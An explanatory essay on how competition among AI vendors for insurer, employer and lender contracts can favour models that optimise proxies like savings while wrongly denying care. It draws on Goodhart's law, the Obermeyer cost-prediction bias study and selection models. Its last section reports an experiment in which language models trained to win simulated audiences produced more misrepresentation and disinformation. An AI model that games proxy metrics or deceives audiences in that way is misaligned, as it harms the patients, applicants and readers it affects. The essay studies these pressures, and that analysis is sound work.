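# How procurement competition selects AI vendors for harmful proxy objectives

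## Buyers, vendors and the people their models judge

Insurers, employers and lenders decide whether to pay for a treatment, interview an applicant or grant a loan. Many buy the model that makes or shapes these decisions from an outside vendor, and they compare vendors on things they can count, such as money saved, requests denied or cost per hire. The people being judged usually have no say in that comparison. If the models with the best figures also wrongly reject more people, competition for contracts can spread harmful models through a market, even if no buyer asked for harm and no developer intended it. The problem concerns both procurement, which is how organisations buy things, and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals they should.

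In September 2022 the Ohio Department of Medicaid, which runs public health insurance for more than three million people on low incomes, began looking for a company to screen treatment requests. Much of the job was prior authorization, a requirement that a health insurer approve a treatment before it will pay. The department's request for proposals, *Clinical Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Program* (2022), called for nurses and physicians to do the reviewing and did not mention AI. Two companies bid, Permedion and Kepro. The purchase is still a useful example because the department documented nearly all of it, and an insurer buying a screening model faces the same gaps in what it can know.

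The department is the client, the organisation that buys a model or a decision service. Permedion and Kepro are vendors, outside companies that supply the model or make decisions with it. A patient whose doctor asks for home nursing is the decision subject, the person the model (or here the reviewer) judges. In hiring, the decision subject is the applicant, and in lending, it is the borrower.

The client chooses the vendor and pays it, in this case with public money, but much of the harm from the vendor's errors falls on patients. If the vendor approves an unnecessary treatment, the client pays for it, and the patient may also suffer if the treatment carries risks. If the vendor refuses a needed treatment, the client saves money that month, while the patient goes without, pays privately or appeals. Some of the cost can return to the client later, for example if an untreated condition leads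 to a hospital stay, but by then it is hard to trace to one refusal.

Nobody knows exactly how much of this work models now do. In a 2024 survey of large health insurers by the association of US state insurance regulators, 37 percent reported using AI for prior authorization, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. The share has probably risen since. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the health policy organisation KFF, cites the same association's broader finding that 84 percent of 93 insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning for some task. Technology companies compete for insurers' business and promise faster and more accurate review.

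### From request to renewal

A large purchase usually starts with a request for proposals, in which the client describes the work and tells bidders how it will compare them. Ohio wanted a measurable reduction in inappropriate use of hospital services. Total use is easy to measure, but deciding whether a given stay was inappropriate takes a medical judgment by someone who has read the record. The department also planned to measure the reduction from baselines in the incumbent vendor's reports, so one vendor's figures would determine the next vendor's target.

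Bidders had to supply two to four sample projects, at least three references and the names of key staff. They also had to disclose formal claims for breach of contract and any adverse government action over their performance. A client can use this information to check that a company has done such work before and has not been in visible trouble. The department's list of required experience does not include a rate of wrongful denials, meaning refusals of something the decision subject was entitled to or qualified for, and a bidder would have struggled to supply an accurate one.

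Buyers of AI do not seem to learn much more at this stage. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a questionnaire of 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments give to AI vendors. Of 39 completed forms, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. Some vendors answered the performance question with business figures instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. Not every buyer minded; one city finance specialist had no interest in the programming and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" The forms were voluntary and many were public, so a private insurer negotiating under a confidentiality agreement may well get more information from a vendor than a city does.

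A demonstration or pilot may come next. Ohio kept an interview or demonstration as an optional last step, at the bidder's expense. For a model, the natural test is to run it on last year's requests, or on live ones for a few months. The client then sees how fast the model works, what share of requests it passes without human review, and how often it agrees with the staff's past decisions. Agreement is a weak test of correctness, because if the staff used to refuse too many back scans, a model that copies their decisions will score well. Where the model would refuse patients whom the staff approved, the client can find out which decision was right only by following those patients, which can take longer than the pilot lasts.

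Then the client scores the bids. Ohio gave 650 points for the technical proposal and 217 for price, with 10 extra for a bidder who accepted its terms without exceptions. Five department employees agreed on the technical scores over four meetings. The results are in the Ohio Department of Medicaid's *Selection of Vendor for Clinical Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Program* (2023):

| Bidder | Technical | Price | Extra | Total |
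|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permedion | 549 | 194.77 | 0 | 743.77 |
| Kepro | 326 | 217 | 10 | 553 |

Kepro lost by a wide margin despite having the better price score, which shows that buyers don't always choose on price alone. The panel rewarded experience, qualified staff and a credible work plan. These are reasonable but indirect signs of careful review, and a company could score well on all of them and still deny too much care.

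The contract determines what the client may inspect after signing. For several kinds of care, Ohio required the vendor to show the department its medical review policies, give clinical reasons for each denial, and have a physician approve any denial based on medical necessity. Many public buyers of AI are in a worse position. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems that vendors control, describes buyers who lack the capacity to evaluate what they buy or to bargain with large technology firms. It also describes vendors who invoke trade secrecy to avoid disclosing their algorithms, training data and decision logic.

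The client reviews the work periodically once it begins. Ohio asked for monthly counts of approvals and denials, and for monthly reports on reconsidered denials and their outcomes. For the separate programme that checks claims after treatment, it wanted a quarterly figure for net savings. The state could also ask for data on inter-rater reliability, which is how often two reviewers reach the same answer on the same case. These data can reveal careless reviewers but not a rule that is too strict, since two reviewers who both apply that rule will agree.

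Reversals on appeal seem a better guide to wrongful denials, though a limited one because few people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private-plan branch of US public insurance for older and disabled people, patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of denials in 2024, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7 percent of those, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. So about 9 percent of all denials were at least partly reversed, and 88.5 percent were never reviewed on appeal. Even if every reversal marks an error and every upheld denial was right, the share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere between 9 and 98 percent. The high reversal rate may mean that most denials are wrongful, or it may arise because people appeal mainly when they have a strong case or because doctors add missing paperwork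 on appeal.

Newer and more detailed reporting has not filled this gap. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports denial rates for standard requests of 12 percent in Medicare Advantage, 14 percent in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 18 percent in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. These totals do not show which services insurers refused, so a client cannot tell from them whether its vendor denies the right requests.

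A client could pay to learn more. Ohio provided for up to four health care studies a year, which could use medical records and surveys of patients about their outcomes, though the vendor would carry them out. By contrast, Stanford HAI reports that many insurers neither document the accuracy of the models they use nor test them for bias.

In the last stage, the client renews the contract or replaces the vendor. Ohio's contract was to run to June 2025, with three possible two-year renewals after that, each conditional on funding, official approvals and satisfactory performance. By then the client can compare the vendor's record with what rivals promise, but it cannot see what a rival would have decided about the same patients unless it paid two vendors to judge the same requests.

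Many purchases skip most of these steps. *Fairness Theatre* lists subscriptions, donations and purchases too cheap to require oversight among the ways AI features enter existing systems without review.

### How vendors earn their fee

Four kinds of fee recur below. Under a flat fee, the client pays a fixed sum for the period. Under a per-decision fee, the client pays for each request the vendor handles. Under a savings-share contract, the client pays the vendor a percentage of the spending the vendor prevents. Under a risk contract, the vendor takes over a budget, pays the claims out of it and keeps what is left.

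ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, found both flat fees and risk contracts in its reporting on EviCore, the largest US company that reviews care for insurers, and noted that under some risk contracts the company splits the savings with the insurer. Its example is an insurer that spends $10 million a year on MRI scans. Suppose this means 10,000 requests at $1,000 each, and the vendor refuses 1,000 of them, so that spending falls to $9 million. With made-up fee levels, the vendor's income before its own costs looks like this:

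| Fee | Vendor's income for the year | Extra income from refusing one more scan |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| $30 per decision | $300,000 | $0 |
| 30 percent of savings | $300,000 | $300 |
| Risk contract with a $10 million budget | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The vendor can also lose money under the risk contract. If doctors order more scans than expected and spending reaches $11 million, it loses $1 million. A savings-share vendor would earn nothing that year but owe nothing. The drawback of a savings-share contract is that the "spending it prevents" depends on an estimate of what the client would have spent without the vendor, which the two sides can dispute every year.

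Ohio asked for a price for each service, fixed for the whole contract period, with no share of savings. A vendor on these terms gains nothing this year by refusing one more request, but it may still care about its savings figures because it wants the client to renew. ProPublica found that EviCore must show savings or its clients will have little reason to stay.

### What "misaligned" means here

A system is misaligned, as the term is used here, when it pursues something other than what it ought to serve. A screening model pursues savings, whether or not it wants anything, if its training, its settings or the vendor's later adjustments push its outputs towards savings.

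This definition leaves open whom or what the system should serve. It could be the client, who pays for it, the decision subject, whose treatment or job is at stake, or the law, which may entitle the decision subject to something the client would rather not provide. A model that refuses covered scans to patients who seldom appeal serves the insurer's budget well but fails the patients and the law. A model that approves every request spends too much from the insurer's point of view, and it may not do patients much good either if some of the treatments are risky and useless.

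A client can have more than one goal. Ohio's stated purpose was to "slow the rate of growth of Medicaid expenditures while improving health outcomes". A vendor that cut spending but left patients sicker would have been misaligned with its own client, even if its savings reports looked excellent. It therefore helps to ask what each system is misaligned with.

### The argument in four premises

The case that competition among vendors can spread harmful models rests on four premises.

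1. **Clients choose on a proxy.** When they award and renew contracts, they compare vendors on a proxy objective, a measurable quantity pursued in place of the outcome it is meant to stand for. Savings can stand in for the removal of useless treatment, and cost per hire for good hiring.
2. **Vendors differ or can adapt.** Some already score better on the proxy than others, or they can change their models in order to score better.
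3. **The proxy parts from the decision subject's interest.** At least over some range, a vendor improves its score by treating decision subjects worse, for example through more wrongful denials.
4. **Nothing else corrects the gap.** Appeals, courts, regulators, bad publicity and the client's own checks do not cost the harmful vendor as much business as its better score brings in.

If all four premises hold, vendors whose models wrong more people will tend to win and keep more contracts. This is true even if no one in the chain wants that result, and whichever of the four fees the client pays. If any premise is false in a given market, the argument gives no reason to expect the outcome there.

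## When a performance measure becomes a harmful proxy

Many performance measures don't harm decision subjects. If an insurer chooses the vendor that answers requests fastest, patients usually benefit too. The argument that competition causes harm applies only to measures that can improve while decision subjects do worse.

V is the outcome a client wants, and M is the proxy objective, the measure that the client or the vendor tries to raise in its place. In scan review, V might be a lower bill for care over several years, and M might be this year's savings on scans. M becomes a harmful proxy when raising it further worsens V or moves costs onto people outside the contract. Refusing scans that would have caught tumours early worsens V because it leaves the client with larger bills later. If patients buy the refused scans themselves, the client's V may improve, but only because the patients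 are paying.

The word "further" matters because the definition concerns the next step from the vendor's current position. Refusing 5 percent of scans might remove waste, while refusing 20 percent might not.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks from advanced AI, explains that a correlation between a measure and a target in one set of cases does not establish that maximising the measure maximises the target. Clients often defend a measure by citing such a correlation. But savings and careful review, for example, may have gone together among vendors whom nobody was ranking on savings. Clients need to test the measure on vendors who are competing to score well on it.

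### Goodhart's law and four ways a proxy fails

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know the idea in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

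The simplest problem is noise. If the measure M equals the true value V plus a random error, choosing the highest M partly selects for luck. Suppose an insurer pilots ten screening models. Their true savings vary by about one percentage point around the average, and luck in the pilot adds an error of the same size. If both follow a bell curve, a model that scores two points above average will tend to be only one point better than average. The insurer saves less than the pilot indicated, but the top scorer was still its best choice.

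Noise does more damage when very large errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that bell-shaped errors weaken a measure only slowly as selection tightens. With heavier-tailed errors, the top scores can come mostly from error, and pushing M higher can then lower V. As a rule of thumb for such cases, the paper suggests that when M and V have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a "benign" case in which the correlation fades but the goal keeps improving, and another in which the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises. A screening market would resemble the second case if the largest savings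 came mainly from wrongful denials.

A proxy can also fail at extreme values, because a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may not hold outside it. Some insurers buy predictions of how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Shortening an average stay from 25 days to 20 might remove unneeded days, while cutting it from 17 to 12 might send home people who cannot yet climb their stairs. The journalists Ross and Herman describe a patient whose coverage ended after a medical director at the vendor NaviHealth cited a predicted stay of 16.6 days. One case can't show where shorter stays start to do harm, but a prediction fitted to typical patients is least reliable for unusual ones.

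A proxy can also rest on a wrong causal link. Medical bills rise with illness, but they also depend on access to care, so a model that predicts bills can miss sick people who can't get treatment. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that treatment people can't get is cheaper by definition. A hospital that made appointments scarce would cut its patients' bills without making anyone healthier. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the label "causal" for interventions like this. They treat selecting people on a measure with an overlooked second cause as a worse version of noise.

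Gaming requires someone who knows the measure and acts to improve their score on it. If a client ranks screening vendors by how few of their denials are reversed on appeal, a vendor could improve its figure by approving requests from doctors who always appeal and refusing more from doctors who never do. Its reversals would fall while its errors grew. A real dispute of this kind, though it isn't about a purchased model, concerns the scores that show how sick a health plan's members are. According to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Schools Senate Committee on Patient Risk Scoring* (2026), a US Senate team examined how UnitedHealth's plans recorded conditions such as arthritis and obesity, while Medicare managers wondered whether the plans made members look too sick. UnitedHealth's plans go to court when they think providers do the same.

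### What the measure leaves out

A scorecard can be incomplete even if it is accurate and hard to game. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, this incompleteness must lead to bad outcomes. In the paper's model, the state of the world has L attributes that people value, s₁ to s_L, and total value U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. An AI system optimises a proxy that counts only J of the attributes, where J < L.

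If the system settles at the proxy's highest point, every omitted attribute must end at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could take a little more from it, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute, and score higher.

Their worked example is a content recommender. Total value is the sum of four attributes, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The same equations can describe a screening vendor whose client counts savings and speed but leaves out access to needed care and clear explanations to patients. With made-up starting values and a floor of zero, the vendor's path could look like this:

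| Savings and speed, each | Access and explanations, each | Scorecard | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early gains on the scorecard also raise total value. After a score of 10, each further gain lowers total value, and the last step raises the score by 1 percent while lowering total value by almost 12 percent.

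The general theorem covers any fixed proxy that omits something and rises with whatever it counts. Optimising it eventually pushes total value below any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

- The system pushes the proxy as far as it will go.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact.)
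- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The last assumption matters a lot in practice. In the table, a minimum of 4 for access and explanations would have stopped the total at 19.7, and an enforced legal minimum might protect patients in the same way. Vendors also rarely push a measure to its limit, because contracts end and doctors complain. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of how far a market will go.

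Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. Total value rises with the proxy if the system must hold the omitted attributes constant. It can also keep rising if a person regularly updates the proxy to count whatever currently matters most, provided the system moves slowly and wastes nothing. A client can similarly change its measures when it renews a contract. But the person in the model sees the state of every attribute and values them all, whereas an insurer sees few of its wrongful denials and may bear little of the harm they cause.

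### A model that predicted cost in place of need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented a failure in a commercial model that health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, models like it scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The clients wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted next year's medical costs.

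The researchers studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, comparing their scores with their diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above that cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of the group put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

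The model did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to distrust and discrimination within medicine.

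They also trained new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The top 3 percent of patients chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, and 14.1 percent of them were Black. The top 3 percent chosen by a model that predicted chronic illness accounted for 12.1 percent of costs, and 26.7 percent of them were Black. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used models by how well they predicted cost, so a buyer who relied on that comparison would have rated a vendor lower for predicting illness instead of cost. The study does not show that any buyer did so, and vendors may have chosen cost because it is readily available in insurance claims.

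The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They hoped to build such improvements into a later version.

Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) named the company as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", because clients were also meant to use other information, above all doctors' expertise. The hospital's enrolments give that defence little support. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those it enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if it had chosen at random among people with similar scores.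 Optum later told the magazine Undark that one health system had used a cost-prediction tool incorrectly. If that is right, the client mistakenly treated cost as need, but this made no difference to the patients.

In October 2019, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the model did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but predicting cost accurately had produced the disparity. The researchers later offered other developers free help in removing bias, according to the health research foundation NIHCM. In testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) said the problem affected a whole family of algorithms built and used in both the public and private sectors.

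### Why a denial rate is ambiguous

The definition is harder to apply to denial rates, because some of the care that doctors request is useless or risky. Stephen Hemsley, who runs UnitedHealth Group, argued to a US House committee that the cost of coverage follows the price and amount of care, and that insurers are among the few with an incentive to keep costs low while maintaining quality (Hemsley, 2026, *Testimony of Stephen J. Hemsley*). Patients pay premiums, so refusing a useless scan can benefit them as well as the insurer.

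Suppose doctors request 1,000 scans at $1,000 each, of which 100 are unneeded, and four vendors judge the same requests:

| Vendor | Unneeded scans refused (of 100) | Needed scans refused (of 900) | Denial rate | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 12% | $120,000 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 12% | $120,000 |
| C | 100 | 25 | 12.5% | $125,000 |
| D | 100 | 125 | 22.5% | $225,000 |

A and B have the same denial rate and the same savings, but B wrongly denies more than three times as many patients. C denies more requests than A but makes fewer errors of both kinds, so a higher denial rate can be better for everyone.

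Let w be the share of requests that are unneeded, a the share of those that the vendor refuses, and b the share of needed requests that it refuses. The denial rate is then wa + (1 − w)b. The client knows this rate but not w, a or b, and many combinations of them give the same rate. With a good estimate of w, the client can sometimes tell that a vendor is refusing needed requests. If 10 percent of requests are unneeded and the vendor refuses 22.5 percent, it must be wrongly refusing at least 12.5 percent of all requests. But estimating w takes the same medical judgment that the client hired the vendor to supply.

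By the definition above, a denial rate is harmful only once further refusals do more damage than the waste they prevent. Until then, raising it can help, but rewarding denials for their own sake is still risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can stay at an intermediate step or move on to its real goal. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the step, the system can earn a higher average score by staying there than by pursuing the goal. Denials are an intermediate step towards less waste. The parallel is loose, since a vendor is not the system in that model, but it suggests that even a small bonus for denials could have a large effect.

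### Errors that leave no record

The harmful range is harder for a client to find because it learns less about wrong refusals than about wrong approvals. When a vendor wrongly approves a scan, the client receives a bill, which it can have reviewed later. But no bill arrives after a refusal, whether the refusal was right or wrong. An appeal would leave a record, but few people appeal.

This one-sided feedback favours strict vendors. A client that reviewed every scan it paid for would find no waste under either C or D, and D would have saved it another $100,000. Without appeals, nothing in the client's accounts would show that D had refused 100 more people who needed a scan. Reviewing paid claims is still worthwhile, because it would show that B let through 80 unneeded scans, compared with A's 10.

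The same gap can affect how a model learns. A vendor can use the results of approved scans to check or retrain its model, but refused scans produce no results. If the model wrongly refuses scans for one type of patient, the vendor may never get the results needed to correct it. Stanford HAI warns that tools trained on past decisions can treat old denials as evidence that care was inappropriate. It adds that a model trained on the outputs staff accept may get worse if they fail to catch its mistakes. The size of this effect is hard to measure because the data lack the cases that would reveal it.

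An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Likewise, a lender sees which of its loans default but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

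## How choosing among vendors changes a market without anyone intending harm

When a vendor refuses too many patients, its client may have asked for strict review, may be paying for it, or may only have picked the vendor with the best savings figures. How to reduce the harm depends on which of these happened. An order to stop changes little if nobody ordered the strictness, and a new fee won't help much if the vendor was already on a flat fee.

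### Instruction, payment incentive and selection

One explanation for a harmful result, instruction, is that the client asked for it or the vendor designed it. Emails, design documents, records of changed settings and timing can show this. For example, if one client asks for stricter review in March, and wrongful denials rise in April among its patients but not among those of the vendor's other clients, the request is the likely cause. A lack of documents is weaker evidence against instruction, because people can give instructions by phone. Savings targets are a borderline case. If only 10 percent of spending is unwarranted, a client that demands savings of 14 percent has asked for wrongful denials, whether or not it knows this.

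Under the payment-incentive explanation, the vendor already under contract earns more from the harmful result. If this explanation is right, the same vendor should wrongly deny more requests for similar patients under a savings-share contract than under a flat fee. EviCore may have the records for this comparison, since ProPublica found it working under both flat fees and risk contracts. But clients that choose risk contracts may want strict review anyway, so following one client as it changes how it pays the vendor would be more convincing.

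Through selection, a harmful result spreads because the vendors that produce it win and keep more contracts. To test this explanation, a researcher needs each vendor's wrongful denial rate and a record of which vendors won which contracts. If selection is at work, vendors with higher wrongful denial rates should gain business, even where every vendor charges the same flat fee.

Selection can raise the market average through sorting, in which clients pick from a fixed set of vendors and each vendor's own rate stays the same. It can also work through pool shift, in which vendors change to be picked and their own rates rise, probably around bids and renewals. Pool shift is easy to confuse with a payment incentive, since a vendor that tightens its review to win the next contract is also after money. But if a vendor on a flat fee tightens its review shortly before a renewal, the current fee can't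 be the reason.

The screening market as a whole could become harsher even if every vendor truthfully said that it had never tightened its review, so asking vendors about their motives won't rule this out. The economist Armen Alchian described this kind of change in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), a paper on how firms survive when nobody can foresee what will be profitable. He imagined that wages rise and every businessman says he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that use less labour still have lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average surviving firm uses less labour than before.

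### Two vendors and a ranking on savings

In another example, vendors A and B charge the same flat fee. Each handles 1,000 requests worth $1,000 each, of which 100 are unwarranted. Appeals reverse one in ten wrongful denials and no correct ones.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted requests refused (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| Warranted requests refused (of 900) | 20 | 70 |
| Denials reversed on appeal | 2 | 7 |
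| Net savings for the client | $98,000 | $143,000 |

A client that ranks vendors by savings picks B, though B catches no more waste than A. After appeals, 63 of B's patients and 18 of A's go without a treatment they were entitled to. B's entire $45,000 lead comes from those 45 additional patients, at $1,000 each.

If more appeals succeeded, B's lead would shrink but not reverse. Even if appeals corrected 90% of wrongful denials, B would still win by $87,000 to $82,000, because every wrongful denial that stands saves the client the price of a treatment. The order would change only if wrongful denials carried an additional cost for the client or vendor, such as a contract penalty.

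Nobody in this example has to want the harm. B's developers may have trained their model on the records of an unusually strict insurer, and the client's staff may believe that the extra $45,000 is waste that A misses. Alchian argued that markets reward results regardless of motive, and that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest" even if everyone is loafing. B wins because its savings figure is higher than A's, and it would win by the same margin if both vendors were bad at finding waste.

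### Sorting as a covariance

Suppose A and B each start with half the market, measured by requests. The market then averages 45 wrongful denials per 1,000 requests. After a round of contracts, B has 75 percent and A has 25 percent, and the average rises to 57.5 even though neither vendor has changed its model.

Biologists have an exact way to describe this kind of change, called the Price equation after the geneticist George Price. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it for any population whose members can grow or shrink in number and can also change. For vendors, let q be a vendor's old market share, q′ its new share, and z its wrongful denials per 1,000 requests. The new average is the sum of q′ times the new z, and the old average is the sum of q times the old z. Adding and subtracting the sum of q′ times the old z splits the difference into two parts:

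change in the average = Σ (q′ − q) × z + Σ q′ × (change in z)

The term with (q′ − q) measures sorting. In the example, it is (0.25 − 0.5) × 20 + (0.75 − 0.5) × 70, or 12.5. The other term is zero because neither vendor changed.

The effect of sorting can also be calculated as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here they are wrongful denials and relative success, meaning a vendor's new share divided by its old one. Wrongful denials are 20 for A and 70 for B, averaging 45. Relative success is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, averaging 1. Multiplying each vendor's two differences from average gives (−0.5) × (−25) = 12.5 for A and 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 for B. The covariance is the average of these products, 12.5, which equals the rise from 45 to 57.5. It would be zero if winning contracts had nothing to do with wrongful denials, and negative if clients tended to drop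 the vendors that wronged more people.

Now suppose A, having lost half its business, tightens its review to win some back and wrongly refuses 40 requests instead of 20. This adds 0.25 × 20 = 5 to the market average, bringing it to 62.5. Of the total rise of 17.5, 12.5 comes from sorting and 5 from the change within A. Economists have measured this kind of split among arbitrators.

The equation does not show why A changed. Frank uses the word "selection" only for the covariance and puts everything else in the remainder. The 5 would be the same if A had moved to a savings-share contract, followed a client's instruction or received a different mix of patients. A researcher also needs evidence about fees, requests and timing to call it pool shift.

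The covariance has a similar limit. A value of 12.5 doesn't show that clients chose B for its savings, because they may have liked its software. Bid scores would help settle this, as would a comparison with clients that rank vendors on something other than savings. The Price equation also can't predict the next round of contracts without further assumptions. Some critics dismiss it as a tautology. Frank accepts that it only re-expresses the total change, but argues that this can still be useful, as other mathematical equivalences are.

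The two parts still leave clients in different positions. If only sorting has happened, a client that learns about B's errors can move to A. If A has also become as strict as B, the client has no careful vendor to move to and has to persuade a current vendor to change or wait for a new one.

### Luck in pilots and the copying of winners

Clients see the results of a pilot, which depend partly on luck, rather than the true figures of $98,000 and $143,000. Suppose each client tries A on 50 requests and B on 50 others, and signs with whichever saves more. By a bell-curve approximation, B comes out ahead about three times in four, which would give it roughly the 75 percent share in the example. With 400 requests for each vendor, B would come out ahead more than 97 times in 100, and the market average would approach 69 wrongful denials. A larger pilot is worse for patients here because it measures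 savings more precisely but still doesn't measure wrongful denials.

Luck can also make a vendor look wiser than it is. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A vendor with a long run of renewals may be similarly lucky, especially if it started out among many competitors.

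Competitors copy the winning vendor's denial rate, and they can do more harm with it than the winner does. Alchian argued that when firms can't tell what causes success, they imitate whatever the visible successes have in common. A competitor may learn that vendor B refuses 15 percent of the requests it screens, but it can't see which refusals were wrongful. To match that rate on 1,000 requests, it must refuse 150. If its weaker model catches only 60 unwarranted requests, it will also refuse 90 warranted ones.

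Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, worked out how far such a process can go when no one cheats. They name three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, the differences must affect who survives or multiplies, and successors must inherit them. Vendors that sell screening can meet these conditions if they differ in strictness, if strictness helps them win contracts, and if they keep their methods from one contract to the next or copy each other.

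"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" simulates 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Journals publish a new finding only if it is positive. Careful work takes longer but produces fewer false positives. Old laboratories close, and those with the most credit for publications start new ones, which inherit their methods with small random changes. The average level of care falls to near its minimum. By the model's formulas, a laboratory at that minimum has a false-positive rate of 67 percent, compared with 5 percent for one at the starting level of care, and publishes almost nine times as many new findings in the same time.

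Repeating studies to check their findings did not prevent this. Smaldino and McElreath ran versions in which up to half of all studies repeated earlier ones, and in which a laboratory whose finding failed to repeat lost 100 times what it had gained from that finding. Care declined more slowly but still collapsed, because some careless laboratories escaped checking and outcompeted the rest. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error that had hidden a temporary boom in repeat studies, but the main result held.

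Appeals are a weaker check than these repeat studies, since few patients appeal and a reversal costs B only the savings on one treatment. But there are also reasons to expect less damage in a real market. The simulation ran for a million steps, while clients renew contracts only every few years. The simulated laboratories also succeed only by publishing, whereas Ohio's panel considered much more than price. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, by Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), says this kind of selection requires a bottleneck that people get through by scoring well on metrics they can exploit. A contract award is such a bottleneck only to the extent that the client relies on those metrics.

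Smaldino and McElreath admit that the historical evidence can't show whether scientists knowingly respond to incentives or do their best within a system that rewards poor methods. They suspect a mixture, and the same may be true of vendors.

### Language models trained to win an audience

There is more direct evidence that AI models can change for the worse when training rewards them for being chosen. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models based each text on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and each task used 1,024 of these for training and another 1,024 for testing.

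A model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o mini then simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it to imitate the version the majority preferred and the reasoning it had written before that version. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check the test outputs for harmful content. El and Zou instructed the models in the prompts to stay truthful, so the instructions do not explain the results.

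The win rate in the table is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50 percent means no gain. The last two columns show the share of outputs that GPT-4o flagged.

| Task and harm | Model and training method | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
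| | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
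| Social media: disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
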